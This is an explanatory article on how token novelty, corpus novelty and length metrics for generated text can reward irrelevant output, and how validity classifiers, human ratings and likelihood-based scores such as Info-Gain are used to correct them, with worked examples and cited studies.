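# Why token novelty and length can reward irrelevant text, and how validity classifiers are used to correct them

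## What these metrics and classifiers are meant to measure

Researchers use novelty scores, length scores and validity classifiers to evaluate text written by a language model, mainly in tasks where the model has to add something to an input. In one such task, the input is an everyday action, and the model adds a circumstance that changes how morally acceptable the action is. In the example behind the title of *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* by Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), setting a fire becomes more acceptable "at a BBQ" and less acceptable "to get revenge". In other tasks, the model supplies the missing conclusion of an argument or the consequence of an event. A chatbot's reply to a remark is a looser example of adding to an input.

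Most such inputs have many good answers. Syed, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generating Informative Conclusions for Argumentative Texts* that one set of premises often supports several conclusions. Much of what people ask chatbots also has many good answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort real user queries in *Artificial Hivemind*, and it classified 26,070 as allowing many plausible answers and 8,817 as not allowing them.

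This is a problem for the older way of evaluating text, which compares the output with a single human-written reference answer. BLEU, a long-established metric of this type, counts the word sequences that the output and reference share. If the reference is "at a BBQ", then "in the fireplace on a cold night" scores almost zero, though it is just as good an answer. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) cites earlier studies that found a poor correlation between BLEU and human ratings of conversation. The alternative is to judge the output against its input, without a reference.

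### New and valid

Judged that way, a good addition needs two properties. It has to be new, meaning that it contains something the input does not. It also has to be valid, meaning that it is acceptable as an answer to that input under a stated labelling rule. Either property is easy to get without the other. Take the input "The only bridge into the town closed for repairs this morning", and ask for a consequence or conclusion:

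| | Valid | Not valid |
|---|---|---|
| **New** | Deliveries to the shops will run late. | Penguins huddle together to keep warm. |
| **Not new** | The only bridge into the town closed this morning. | The town closed for repairs this morning. |

Repeating the input is safe and unrelated text is new, but neither is useful. The sentence at the bottom right uses only words from the input and still gets the facts wrong. A program that only counts words absent from the input would rank the sentence about penguins slightly above the one about deliveries, because the delivery sentence shares the word "the" with the input and the penguin sentence shares no words with it.

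*Overview of the 2022 Validity and Novelty Prediction Shared Task* (Heinisch, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trade-off for conclusions of arguments. Copying or paraphrasing the premise gives a conclusion that is valid but not novel, while adding outside knowledge risks making it novel but not valid. Only 25% of the conclusions in the test set, which mixes human-written, machine-written and randomly drawn ones, were both valid and novel. Unlike word counting, the labelling rule treats new content as novel only if it is related to the premise. A conclusion about something else entirely therefore counts as not novel, which would move the penguin example down to the bottom right cell.

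A chatbot can give sensible replies without saying anything specific to the conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues showed this with a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Human raters called 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot of the time. When the raters judged whether each sensible reply was also specific to the conversation, the trivial bot scored zero and DialoGPT scored 39%. Trained models of the period also tended to give such safe replies. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (Khayrallah, 2020) compared the score a dialogue model gave to "I don't know" with the score it gave to the actual reply in its training data. Reasonable baseline models scored the generic answer higher most of the time, although better training settings could reduce this to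 less than 5% of the time.

Novelty alone can be just as easy to achieve. Liang and McGuinness (2021), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Term Definitions*, extracted about 1.4 million candidate facts from dictionary entries, each in three parts, such as (bartender, AtLocation, bar). Around 99% were new relative to the existing data. For each type of relation, they then hand-checked samples of 50 from the candidates that three scoring models rated most plausible. At best, half of a sample was valid, and usually far less.

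### Informativeness

The reply "I don't know" shows a gap in the table. As an answer to "Which bridge closed?", it repeats none of the question's words, and raters may well accept it, but it tells the reader almost nothing. Researchers ultimately want informativeness, which is how much a text tells the reader that is both new and relevant. Khayrallah ties this to philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of Quantity, which asks a speaker to be informative. Token novelty (the number or share of words in the output that do not occur in the input) and the length score (the number of words or tokens in the output) are attempts to measure informativeness by counting.

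Papers use "informative" differently. Syed and colleagues call a conclusion informative if it is specific. For a passage on how caffeine affects the body, "Caffeine improves physical performance" is informative because it names a particular concept, while "Caffeine is good" only indicates a stance. A specific sentence could still copy the passage word for word, so specificity is only part of informativeness as defined above.

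Newness and validity also don't determine how much an addition is worth. Liang and McGuinness mined the fact that a camper is found in a tent. This was valid and new to their knowledge base, but the knowledge base already contained the fact that a camper can sleep in a tent. They found it hard to decide whether the extra entry was worth having, and suggested testing whether such entries improve a practical application like question answering.

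### New relative to what

Token novelty compares an output with its input. Corpus novelty is the share of the output's word sequences (n-grams) that do not occur in a large body of text, usually the model's training data. Papers often call either one just "novelty", although they measure different things.

Comparing a model's output with its input shows whether the model has added anything for the reader. In *Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation*, Gurcke, Alshomary and Wachsmuth (2021) asked raters about this kind of novelty to rule out conclusions that the model had merely copied from the argument. Comparing the output with the training data shows whether the model is repeating text it was trained on. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) needed fully open models for this comparison in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, because only these let them search the training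 text, which was 2.6 trillion tokens for one model and 4.2 trillion for the other.

An output can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The reply "Better late than never" to the news about the bridge is entirely new relative to the input but appears many times in any large corpus. A verbatim copy of a report that a journalist wrote this morning has zero token novelty, yet much of its wording may not appear in any training corpus.

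Corpus novelty, like token novelty, needs to be paired with a measure of quality. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) defines "originality" as the share of unseen n-grams and reserves "novelty" for text that is both original and of high quality, because rare output may be nonsensical. Saakyan and colleagues start from the standard definition of creativity in psychology, which combines novelty with appropriateness, and divide appropriateness into two conditions. An expression must make sense on its own, which "he tended at cloud finger" does not, and it must also make sense in the passage. The second condition is closer to validity because it depends on the surrounding text.

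### Relevance, truth and validity

Text is relevant if it is on the topic of the input, and true if it agrees with the facts. "Penguins huddle together to keep warm" is true but irrelevant, while "The town closed for repairs this morning" is relevant but false. Validity is distinct from both relevance and truth, although a labelling rule may require one or both.

A valid argument can have a false conclusion. In the reasoning task in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. Both valid and invalid arguments can be plausible or implausible. For example, the argument "all birds can swim, and a sparrow is a bird, so a sparrow can swim" is valid but implausible. A system that marks it invalid because sparrows cannot swim has made a mistake.

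Few everyday additions follow from their input with that kind of certainty. The late deliveries in the table do not, because the shops might have stocked up in advance. Inferences of this sort are *defeasible*: further information can weaken or overturn them. Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, give the example of concluding that something flies because it is a bird, and then learning that it is a penguin. In *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) the starting point is a group of people around a rectangular table, which suggests a work meeting until one hears that the people are toddlers. A rule that demanded strict logical consequence would throw out nearly every interesting addition, so most tasks settle for something looser. They do not settle for the same thing:

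| Task | What "valid" (or its equivalent) means | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | The conclusion follows from the premises, plausible or not | *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* |
| Conclusion of an argument | Logic, common sense or world knowledge links the premise to the conclusion, possibly defeasibly | Heinisch and colleagues |
| Circumstance for an action | It shifts the action's moral acceptability in the requested direction | Rao and colleagues |
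| Commonsense fact | Human judges find it plausible | Liang and McGuinness |
| Chat reply ("sensible") | It is completely reasonable in context, and not factually wrong | Adiwardana and colleagues |

A figure such as "80% valid" means little unless one knows the rule behind it, because the rules differ between tasks. Heinisch and colleagues count a conclusion that repeats its premise as trivially valid, whereas Rao and colleagues count a circumstance that repeats the action as invalid because it leaves the moral judgement unchanged. A factual error disqualifies a chat reply, but a hypothetical circumstance such as "at a BBQ" can hardly be true or false. In the moral task, wording can also be new and on topic without affecting the judgement. One error Rao and colleagues found in their own model's output was "staying up all night while in a relationship", which adds a detail that might matter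 for some other action but makes no difference to this one.

### What human evaluation involves

The most direct way to learn whether outputs are valid is to ask people. Researchers typically ask several raters a fixed question about each output and keep the majority answer. They also report an agreement statistic, which measures how consistently the raters answered. Poor agreement means either that the question is unclear or that people disagree about the answer.

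Validity is harder to agree on than grammar, at least in moral questions. Rao and colleagues had three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rate each circumstance their models generated. All three agreed on validity in 57% of cases, and at least two agreed in 82%. All three agreed on whether the language was fluent and grammatical in more than 90% of cases.

Raw percentages somewhat overstate how consistent raters are, because people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Adiwardana and colleagues, who used five raters per reply, report 76% agreement on sensibleness but an alpha of only 0.42. For specificity, agreement was 66% and alpha was 0.30.

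The choice of statistic can change measured agreement a good deal. In the study by Saakyan and colleagues, raters marked only about 7% of expressions as novel. When a label is that rare, the usual corrections for chance agreement can give a low score to raters who hardly ever differ. The study therefore used a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement on a yes-or-no question at one half. The mean for novelty was 0.78, which corresponds to raters giving matching answers about 89% of the time. Because alpha corrects for chance differently, comparing this 0.78 with an alpha of 0.42 doesn't show that writers agree about novelty nearly twice as well as crowdworkers agree about sense.

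Better instructions will not remove all disagreement between raters. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent judgements per example on open-ended queries, and often found the raters divided over which of two good responses was better. A majority vote gives a 13 to 12 split the same label as a unanimous verdict. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their data, where voting settled cases on which different groups might really disagree.

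Human evaluation is also expensive. Rao and colleagues aimed to pay $15 an hour, and Syed and colleagues paid two expert writers about $30 an hour. Saakyan and colleagues paid professional writers around $100 for each batch of ten passages, which took two to three hours. With three writers on each of ten batches, the main study of 100 passages cost roughly $3,000 in fees. Adiwardana and colleagues needed five raters for each of 1,477 replies, or 7,385 sets of answers, and had to collect a new set for every version of the chatbot they wanted to compare. Rao and colleagues released 578,000 machine-written circumstances and say they could not have people check them all. Researchers therefore want automatic substitutes, which can score a new model the same afternoon and can score every item in a large dataset.

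### Classifiers, thresholds and two kinds of error

A validity classifier is a model trained on outputs that people have marked valid or invalid, and it predicts the label for outputs that nobody has marked. Papers also call it a critic or a discriminator. It normally gives each output a score between 0 and 1, and an output counts as valid if its score is above a threshold. Precision is the share of the outputs above the threshold that people would accept. Recall is the share of all the outputs people would accept that score above the threshold.

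Suppose a model writes 100 conclusions and human raters would accept 60 of them. The classifier scores 50 above its threshold, and 45 of those are among the 60. Precision is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and recall is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. Rao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 when selecting text to train their models on, and at 0.96 for the dataset they released, where a bad entry would do more harm than a missing good one.

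The pass rate and the human validity rate are easy to confuse. In the same example, the pass rate, the share of outputs above the threshold, is 50%, and the human validity rate, the share that people accept, is 60%. The classifier passed 5 conclusions that people would reject and held back 15 that they would accept, and the 10-point difference between the rates reflects only the net effect of those errors. If the classifier had made 15 errors in each direction, the two rates would have been equal even though it was wrong about 30 of the 100 conclusions.

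## How novelty and length scores are computed, and why irrelevant text does well

Token novelty and length can be computed from the input and output alone, in a few lines of code. Let $x$ be the input, $V_x$ the set of words in it, and $y$ an output of $|y|$ words.

- Count of new words: $C(x,y)$, the number of words in $y$ that are not in $V_x$.
- Share of new words: $C(x,y)\,/\,|y|$.
- Length score: $|y|$.
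- Corpus novelty: the number of n-grams in $y$ that do not occur in a reference corpus, divided by $|y|-n+1$, which is the number of n-grams that $y$ contains.

The count and the share are both forms of token novelty, and researchers still use scores of this kind. In *EvalAgent*, Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes criteria for judging a piece of writing, and measured how far each criterion went beyond the user's request as one minus its word overlap with the request. Researchers often use length less formally. Rao and colleagues, for example, call their moral circumstances concrete and specific and give their average length, 11.7 words, in the same sentence.

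### Choices behind the formulas

Novelty and length scores depend on how the text is split into units. *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation* (2023) measures sentence length in words, as split by the language-processing library spaCy. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, count the language model's tokens, which are often fragments of words. Even a rare word splits into common fragments, so almost no single fragment is new to a large corpus. Rare words also tend to split into more fragments, so a length score in tokens can rise while the word count stays the same.

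The novelty score also depends on how words are matched. Take the input "setting a fire" and the output "the fires were set", which adds nothing. If a program compares exact spellings, all four output words count as new. Stemming, which cuts words down to a common root, matches "fires" with "fire" and "set" with "setting", leaving only "the" and "were" as new. Removing stop words (common function words such as these) leaves none. Together, these choices lower the score from 100% to zero, yet papers often mention them only in an appendix.

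Repeated words are another choice. *A more abstractive summarization model* (2020) counts each distinct n-gram once. With $G_n(\cdot)$ for the set of distinct n-grams in a text, its novelty score is

$$N_n(x,y)=\frac{|G_n(y)\setminus G_n(x)|}{|G_n(y)|}.$$

Under this rule an output can't raise its count by repeating the same new word ten times. It could under the simple count above.

The choice of $n$ matters most, because it can make the same summaries look almost entirely copied or half new. In the same paper, only about 2% of the single words in human-written summaries were absent from the source article, but 50% of the two-word sequences were. For a summariser that could copy words from the source, the figures were 0.07% and 13.5%.

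The range is wider still for corpus novelty. Merrill and colleagues illustrate the calculation with characters in place of words. If the corpus consists of "hello" and "world" and the output is "lloyd", one of the output's five characters is new (the y), as are two of its four pairs, two of its three triples and both of its four-character sequences. Novelty can only rise with $n$, because any sequence that contains a new sequence is also new. Their main experiment compared text from Pythia-12B with the Pile, the public dataset of 334 billion tokens on which the model was trained. The share of new sequences was 8% for two-token sequences and 93% for ten-token sequences.

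Searching 334 billion tokens separately for every sequence would be far too slow, so the researchers built an index. For each position in the output, it gives the length of the longest sequence ending there that also occurs in the corpus. For "lloyd" these lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1. An n-gram is new exactly when the length at its last position is less than $n$, so one pass over the output gives the novelty for every $n$.

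Novelty can also be measured over whole facts. In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) trained a model to complete commonsense facts such as (take a nap, Causes, have energy). On one dataset, 59% of its completed facts did not occur in the training data, but fewer than 4% ended in a new phrase. On another dataset, every completed fact counted as new because none of the test events occurred in training. Some of the new facts were shortened versions of old ones. For example, the model produced "doctor, CapableOf, save life", and the training data contained "doctor, CapableOf, save person life".

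Bosselut and colleagues measured how new the facts were by counting the word changes needed to turn each new phrase into the nearest training phrase, ignoring stop words, and dividing by the length of the longer phrase. The trimmed doctor fact needs one change in three words, so it scores 0.33. More than three quarters of the new facts scored at least 0.5, so most were more than light edits. But the distance measures only wording. The model also produced "finger, AtLocation, your finger", which was new to the corpus but repeats its own input and, as a human judge noted, isn't plausible.

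### A worked example

The input is again "setting a fire", and the task is to give a circumstance that changes how acceptable the action is. "At a BBQ" and "in a field of dry grass" come from Rao and colleagues. "Lighting a fire" only paraphrases the input, and the last candidate is unrelated to it. The program ignores capitalization and does no stemming.

| Candidate | New words | Share new | Length | New content words |
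|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighting a fire | 1 | 33% | 3 | 1 |
| at a BBQ | 2 | 67% | 3 | 1 |
| in a field of dry grass | 5 | 83% | 6 | 3 |
| while the committee reviewed quarterly shipping invoices | 7 | 100% | 7 | 5 |

The scores rank the first three candidates roughly correctly. The paraphrase comes last or ties for last in every column, and the field of dry grass, the most specific of the valid circumstances, scores higher than the BBQ. Someone who tested the metric only on sensible outputs might well conclude that it works.

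The irrelevant candidate, the committee, then scores highest on the count and share of new words and on length. Removing function words doesn't change this ranking enough to help, even though "a" is the only input word that either valid circumstance reuses. The committee still has five new content words to the dry grass's three, and the share no longer distinguishes the candidates, because the BBQ, the dry grass and the committee all score 100%.

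Corpus novelty would probably give the same winner, because "At a BBQ" must occur many times in any large collection of web text, while "committee reviewed quarterly shipping invoices" may well not occur at all.

### Why the formula favours irrelevance

The token novelty formula uses the input only as a list of words to avoid. Any text that avoids them gets the maximum share of novel tokens, and the maximum count for its length. Nothing in the formula raises the score when the output is about fire, or about anything that affects whether a fire is acceptable.

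Text can easily avoid the words on the list. The word "a" makes up roughly 2% of ordinary English text, and "setting" and "fire" are much rarer. If we treat words as independent, a random stretch of seven words has about an 87% chance ($0.98^7$) of containing none of the three words and therefore scoring 100%. Nearly all such stretches are irrelevant because most text is about something other than fires.

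Token novelty penalizes relevant text, because staying on topic usually means reusing some of the input's words. This overlap is so reliable that search engines have long used it as evidence that a document matches a query. The penalty is mild for a three-word input, where a writer can easily avoid "setting" and "fire", but it grows with the length of the input. Someone who continues a 300-word argument about a bridge can hardly avoid the word "bridge", and the input will also contain most of the common function words.

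The length score doesn't use the input, so an irrelevant sentence scores the same as a relevant one with the same number of words. Adding an irrelevant clause to a good answer always raises the score.

### Accident, selection and training

How much harm this does depends on how the high-scoring text came about. The harm is mildest when a model occasionally makes a mistake that happens to score well. Rao and colleagues list real examples, including the pointless detail mentioned earlier, "while in a relationship" added to "staying up all night", in which all four words are new. For "participating in a chess team", their final model added that the members were all convicted criminals, which they class as infeasible or unnatural. Of the 15 words in the model's wording, 13 are new.

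Such accidents shift an average only slightly, but they can put a worse system ahead. Suppose one system always stays on topic and averages 80% new words, while another does the same nine times in ten and otherwise produces irrelevant text in which every word is new. The second system averages 82%.

Researchers often sample several outputs for each input and keep the one that scores highest, which makes the problem much worse. If 5% of a model's samples are irrelevant and an irrelevant sample always gets the top novelty score, then the selected output is irrelevant 40% of the time with ten samples ($1-0.95^{10}$) and 92% of the time with 50. More sampling ought to help, but here it makes an irrelevant selection more likely, even though the model's error rate is still 5%.

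Choosing a model's settings by their novelty score is also a form of selection. Merrill and colleagues found that 69% of Pythia's ten-token sequences were new when the model always took the most likely next token, compared with 93% under ordinary random sampling. But randomness can reduce accuracy, and a researcher who tuned for novelty alone wouldn't see that loss. On one dataset, human judges accepted 78% of COMET's completions when it took the most likely word each time, and 44% when it drew ten completions at random from the most likely words. The comparison isn't quite even, since ten different completions are less likely to all be correct than one is.

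Training a model on the score can make it produce irrelevant text more often. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) used the share of new n-grams as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. With that reward alone, the best strategy would be to write about anything except the article. The paper also rewards overlap with a human-written summary, which keeps the output on topic. Open-ended tasks have no single reference to use for this second reward.

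### Repairs that need no labels

Researchers have adjusted novelty and length scores in many ways without collecting human judgements of validity. Most of these adjustments address a real fault, but not the tendency to reward irrelevant text.

It is natural to give rare words more weight, since "grass" is more informative than "in". A common weight is the natural logarithm of the total number of documents in a corpus divided by the number that contain the word. If "grass" occurs in one document in 100 and "invoices" in one in 1,000, their weights are 4.6 and 6.9, which widens the committee text's lead. Wadhwa and colleagues score a criterion by its single rarest word, such as "deprivation" in a criterion about sleep deprivation, and measure rarity within the pool of criteria that the compared systems produced. If most of that pool is on topic, a word from another subject will be rare in it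 almost by definition. Their system checks relevance separately, by having a language model rank the criteria.

Vocabulary lists have the same gap. *F-Eval* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of basic language abilities, credits a model for using advanced words and phrases from textbooks and exam guidelines, whether or not they suit the sentence. *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation* even uses rarity as a warning sign. To find malformed words, it counts words that never occur in 30,000 news articles, while noting that some will be proper names. A very rare word may be a precise choice, a name or a typing error, and you can't tell which from its frequency alone.

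Dividing by length stops a long output from winning merely by being long. That is the step from count to share, and the irrelevant candidate scores 100% on share. Dividing also creates a new problem, because a very short output can reach 100% with one or two new words. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* corrects for this by scaling the share by the length of the output relative to a human reference $y^{*}$. For single words, with no repeats, the two lengths cancel:

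$$\frac{C}{|y|}\times\frac{|y|}{|y^{*}|}=\frac{C}{|y^{*}|}.$$

The result is the original count divided by a constant. With "at a BBQ" as the reference, the committee scores 2.33 and the dry grass 1.67.

A cap limits how much an output can gain by being longer. *A New Approach to Overgenerating and Scoring Abstractive Summaries* (2021) gives a summary a fixed reward per word up to a predicted suitable length, and nothing beyond it. In the fire example, a cap of five new words would give the committee and the dry grass the same score. No cap could rank the committee lower, because capping can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two scores. The summarisation system accounts for the source in another part of the score, the probability that the summariser assigns to the summary given the article.

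One can also measure distance in meaning instead of wording, using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. This handles paraphrase, since "lighting a fire" lies close to "setting a fire", but irrelevant text still lies far away and scores as well as before. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) measures distance from the training corpus and acknowledges that nonsense is far from the corpus but has no value, so reliable scores require filtering for correctness. The researchers read 50 free-form outputs from each of four small models and removed between zero and eight per model as incoherent, which did not change the trends they had reported. The sample is small, but the result suggests that accidental nonsense needn't distort a comparison between models when nobody is selecting for it.

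#### Likelihood-based scores

A language model assigns a probability to any text given what comes before it, so it can score an output in relation to its input. The simplest such score is surprisal, $-\log P(y\mid x)$, which is high when the output $y$ is hard to predict from the input $x$. Using surprisal to measure informativeness still rewards irrelevant text, because irrelevant text is very hard to predict.

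A model predicts each word from all the words before it, so the later words of a phrase can be easy to predict even when the phrase as a whole is unexpected. *What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026), which studies how to recommend quotations that are unexpected but fit the context, found that this bias systematically distorts surprisal and a related measure. Embedding distance did not have the bias but also failed to capture novelty in context accurately.

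Sun and colleagues avoid treating more surprise as better. A model continues an unfinished essay or story, and a second model computes the average log-probability per token of the prompt $C$ and of the continuation $X$. The informativeness score is the size of the gap:

$$\text{Info}(X,C)=\left|\frac{1}{|X|}\log P(X\mid C)-\frac{1}{|C|}\log P(C)\right|.$$

A small gap is good. A continuation that repeats the prompt is much easier to predict than the prompt was, and one that changes the subject is much harder, so both produce a large gap. The measure is therefore partly a test of relevance, and Sun and colleagues say that too much new information may mean the model has introduced unrelated content.

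The test measures relevance only indirectly, though, through how predictable the text is. Like irrelevant text, a brilliant and relevant turn in an essay is hard to predict. A closing summary is easy to predict, and summary paragraphs often scored poorly, so the researchers had to check that the real continuations of their prompts scored well. Averaging can also hide problems. Suppose the prompt averages −3 per token, and the continuation is half repetition at −1 and half irrelevant text at −5. The continuation also averages −3, so the gap is zero.

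Info-Gain more plausibly tests relevance, because it works in the other direction, measuring how well the new text predicts the input. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) designed it in *A Benchmark for Text Expansion* for a task in which a model inserts descriptive phrases into a sentence without changing the original words. Their example sentence is "my favorite sport is basketball". A trivial expansion adds "i'm sure that" and "as you know", which would fit almost any sentence. An informative one adds "besides tennis", "personal", "of all time" and "and i'm a huge fan".

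To compute the score, one deletes the original words, leaves the inserted phrases in place with blanks between them, and has a language model fill in the blanks. Perplexity measures how hard this is. It is roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model is choosing at each step, so lower is easier. The formula compares the perplexity of the original sentence given the inserted phrases (Infill-PPL) with its perplexity given no help (Inherent-PPL):

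$$\text{Info-Gain}=\frac{\text{Inherent-PPL}}{\text{Infill-PPL}}\times\text{Diff-Distinct}.$$

Diff-Distinct is the share of distinct n-grams in the inserted phrases that do not occur in the original, averaged over lengths of one to four words. The score includes it to penalize copying the original, which would make the blanks very easy to fill. Token novelty has only this small role, and the rest of the score depends on the ratio.

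If the original sentence has a perplexity of 40 alone and 10 with the inserted phrases, the ratio is 4. Irrelevant phrases don't make the original sentence easier to predict, so its perplexity stays near 40 and the ratio near 1, even though every inserted word is new. The fine-tuned English systems that Chen and colleagues tested scored between 3.4 and 3.8 on average, and human-edited expansions scored 4.55. The metric correlated fairly strongly with human ratings of informativeness (0.78).

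Info-Gain therefore tests whether the new text is associated with the input, which word counting does not, but associated text can still be invalid. "My favorite sport is football rather than basketball" contradicts the original and gets the lowest coherence score under the researchers' rating guide, yet "football rather than" is an excellent clue that the missing words are about a favourite sport. For this reason, the researchers measure coherence separately, with a model that judges whether the expanded sentence still implies the original. They do not check facts. In the moral task, a list of words like "smoke, matches, arson" would help a model guess "setting a fire" even though it isn't a circumstance. "To get revenge" is a perfectly good answer but would help very little, since people do many different things for revenge.

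The method also requires the expansion to keep every original word, so that the new words can be identified. ChatGPT did this in only 2.4% of its English expansions because it tended to rewrite the whole sentence, so Chen and colleagues could not report a meaningful score for it.

Where a task ends in a definite answer, the answer can supply the relevance. *IAPO* (2026), a method for shortening the reasoning that models write before they answer, defines the informativeness of a token $o_t$ as the conditional mutual information

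$$I(y;\,o_t\mid q,\,o_{<t}),$$

where $q$ is the question, $o_{<t}$ the reasoning so far and $y$ the model's final answer. This is the amount by which seeing the token reduces uncertainty about the answer. A remark about shipping invoices in the middle of a geometry problem reduces it by nothing and scores zero, however rare its words are. The answer in the formula is the one the model reaches, though, so a confident step towards a wrong answer counts as informative. And a request for a circumstance that makes a fire acceptable has no single final answer to measure against.

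### Useful additions that score nothing

Token novelty also fails in the opposite direction, when an output makes a new claim using words already in the input. In the earlier argument about birds that can swim, the conclusion "a sparrow can swim" appears in neither premise, but all four of its words occur in the premises, so it scores zero. This happens with every argument of this form, because the conclusion recombines terms from the premises.

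Longer n-grams help somewhat. "Sparrow can" is a new pair, so the conclusion scores one out of three on two-word sequences, and Info-Gain's average would give it 0.58. But the n-gram score also rises for any new word order, sensible or not. The scrambled "swim can a sparrow" scores two out of three on pairs, twice the correct conclusion's score.

Wadhwa and colleagues found that criteria that broke the user's request into parts had the lowest novelty of any they tested, averaging 0.50 against 0.88 for criteria drawn from expert advice on the web, yet human raters found them the most useful. Measuring novelty against a corpus can also miss creative text. Saakyan and colleagues found that a fair number of the expressions that writers judged creative contained no unusual n-grams.

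New-word counts and length scores also undervalue short answers. "Accidentally" changes the moral judgement of setting a fire at least as much as any candidate in the table, but it has the lowest length score and ties with the paraphrase for the fewest new words. The paraphrase gets credit for replacing "setting" with "lighting". Measures other than simple counts can also be sensitive to wording. *GENIE* (2026) tested existing measures of creativity, diversity and novelty on creative writing, and found that they either picked up irrelevant properties of the text or changed when someone merely paraphrased it.

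*GENIE* itself compares features of the content. A language model writes questions specific to the prompt and answers them for each response. The score depends on how unusual those answers are among a defined set of other responses. For the fire, the questions might be where it happens and why. "Lighting a fire" would gain nothing from its new verb, and "accidentally" would get credit for answering the second question in one word. The questions also bring in some relevance, since text about shipping invoices answers neither. The drawback is that language models do nearly every step, from writing the questions to judging whether two answers are alike, so the score is only as reliable as their judgement.

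## How novelty and length scores compare with human judgement

The faults described so far follow from the formulas, but how much they matter in practice depends on what models write and what readers think of it. Saakyan and colleagues gathered detailed evidence on corpus novelty by asking 26 professional writers to judge passages of fiction phrase by phrase.

### Corpus novelty and creative writing

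The main study used 100 passages of about 400 words each. Half came from fiction in *The New Yorker*, and two open models, OLMo (7 billion parameters) and the later OLMo-2 (32 billion), wrote the rest. To keep the subjects similar, the researchers gave each model a one-sentence summary of a published passage and asked for a new passage in the same author's style.

They then split every passage into short expressions, mostly at punctuation marks, and highlighted about half of them, those with at least a modest share of new n-grams. For each highlighted expression, three writers said whether it made sense on its own, whether it made sense in the passage, and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative for any writer who answered yes to all three questions. Writers could also mark creative expressions that the researchers had not highlighted. Including a small follow-up on two commercial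 models, the researchers collected 8,618 sets of answers about 2,783 expressions.

The study measured corpus novelty by a form of perplexity instead of the share of unseen n-grams. For each word, a program finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the training corpus, then calculates the word's probability as the share of those occurrences that it follows. If "better late than" occurred 1,000 times and "never" followed 990 times, the probability of "never" would be 0.99. An expression has high perplexity when its words rarely follow one another in the corpus.

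Each standard deviation increase in corpus novelty (on a log scale) multiplied the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative by about 1.96. But for human-written text and a typical writer, the study's fitted model implies only a 3.6% chance of that judgement at average novelty, 6.8% one standard deviation higher and 12.5% two higher. A score can therefore predict creativity and still be wrong about most of the expressions it ranks highest. In the top quarter for corpus novelty, about 91% of the ratings were not "creative", and 79% of the distinct expressions received no "creative" ratings.

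The score also missed some creative writing. About 25% of the creative expressions had below-average corpus novelty, and 8% were in the lowest quarter. One of these was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing a narrator's emotional distance from his partner. Its words are ordinary, and its effect depends on the surrounding story.

The analysis probably overstates the link between novelty and judged creativity. The regression counts any expression that nobody highlighted as not creative, even though the researchers never asked about it directly. They chose which expressions to highlight by their new n-grams, so the expressions counted as not creative by default are mostly the less novel ones.

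Corpus novelty was also associated with different things in human and machine text. The researchers excluded expressions that made no sense on their own and checked whether the rest fitted the passage. The percentages below are calculated from their fitted coefficients, again for a typical writer and passage.

| Text by | Change in log-odds of fitting, per standard deviation of novelty | Does not fit, at average novelty | Does not fit, two standard deviations higher |
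|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.01 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| OLMo | −0.17 | 8.1% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2 | −0.48 | 1.3% | 3.2% |

Unusual phrases fitted their context less well than ordinary ones in the models' text, but not in the human authors' text. At average novelty, OLMo-2 misplaced fewer expressions than the human authors did, but its error rate more than doubled as its wording became rarer. Nearly all of its rare phrases still fitted, so high corpus novelty in a model's text is only weak evidence of a mistake.

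The follow-up tested GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, two leading models in 2025, on five passages each. The odds of an expression being creative were about half as high for the models as for humans. The slopes for fit were again negative, but with so few passages, this could easily be due to chance. The researchers also could not search these models' training data. In one example of the problem, GPT-5 wrote that a character says the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase scored high on corpus novelty but did not fit its passage.

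Over whole passages, corpus novelty matched expert judgement somewhat better. Saakyan and colleagues used the Creativity Index, a metric that relies heavily on n-gram novelty, to score the passages in 450 comparisons. In each, expert writers chose between a trained writer's imitation of a famous author and a language model's. A one-standard-deviation advantage on the index multiplied the odds of being preferred by 1.66, slightly less than the same advantage in novelty ratings from a prompted GPT-5. Part of this association may be indirect. If people use rarer wording than models and experts prefer people's writing for other reasons, the index will predict the experts' choices without measuring what they liked.

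#### What carries over to token novelty

These results are for novelty relative to a training corpus, in fiction, where the text doesn't have to answer an input. The 91% figure may therefore not apply to token novelty in other tasks, such as the moral task.

The way the writers used the word "novel" does carry over. Only 3% of their "novel" ratings went to expressions that the same writer had marked as making no sense, and only 5% to expressions that did not fit. Although the questions were separate, the writers mostly reserved "novel" for expressions that made sense and fit. Nothing in the corpus formula or the input formula restricts novelty in this way.

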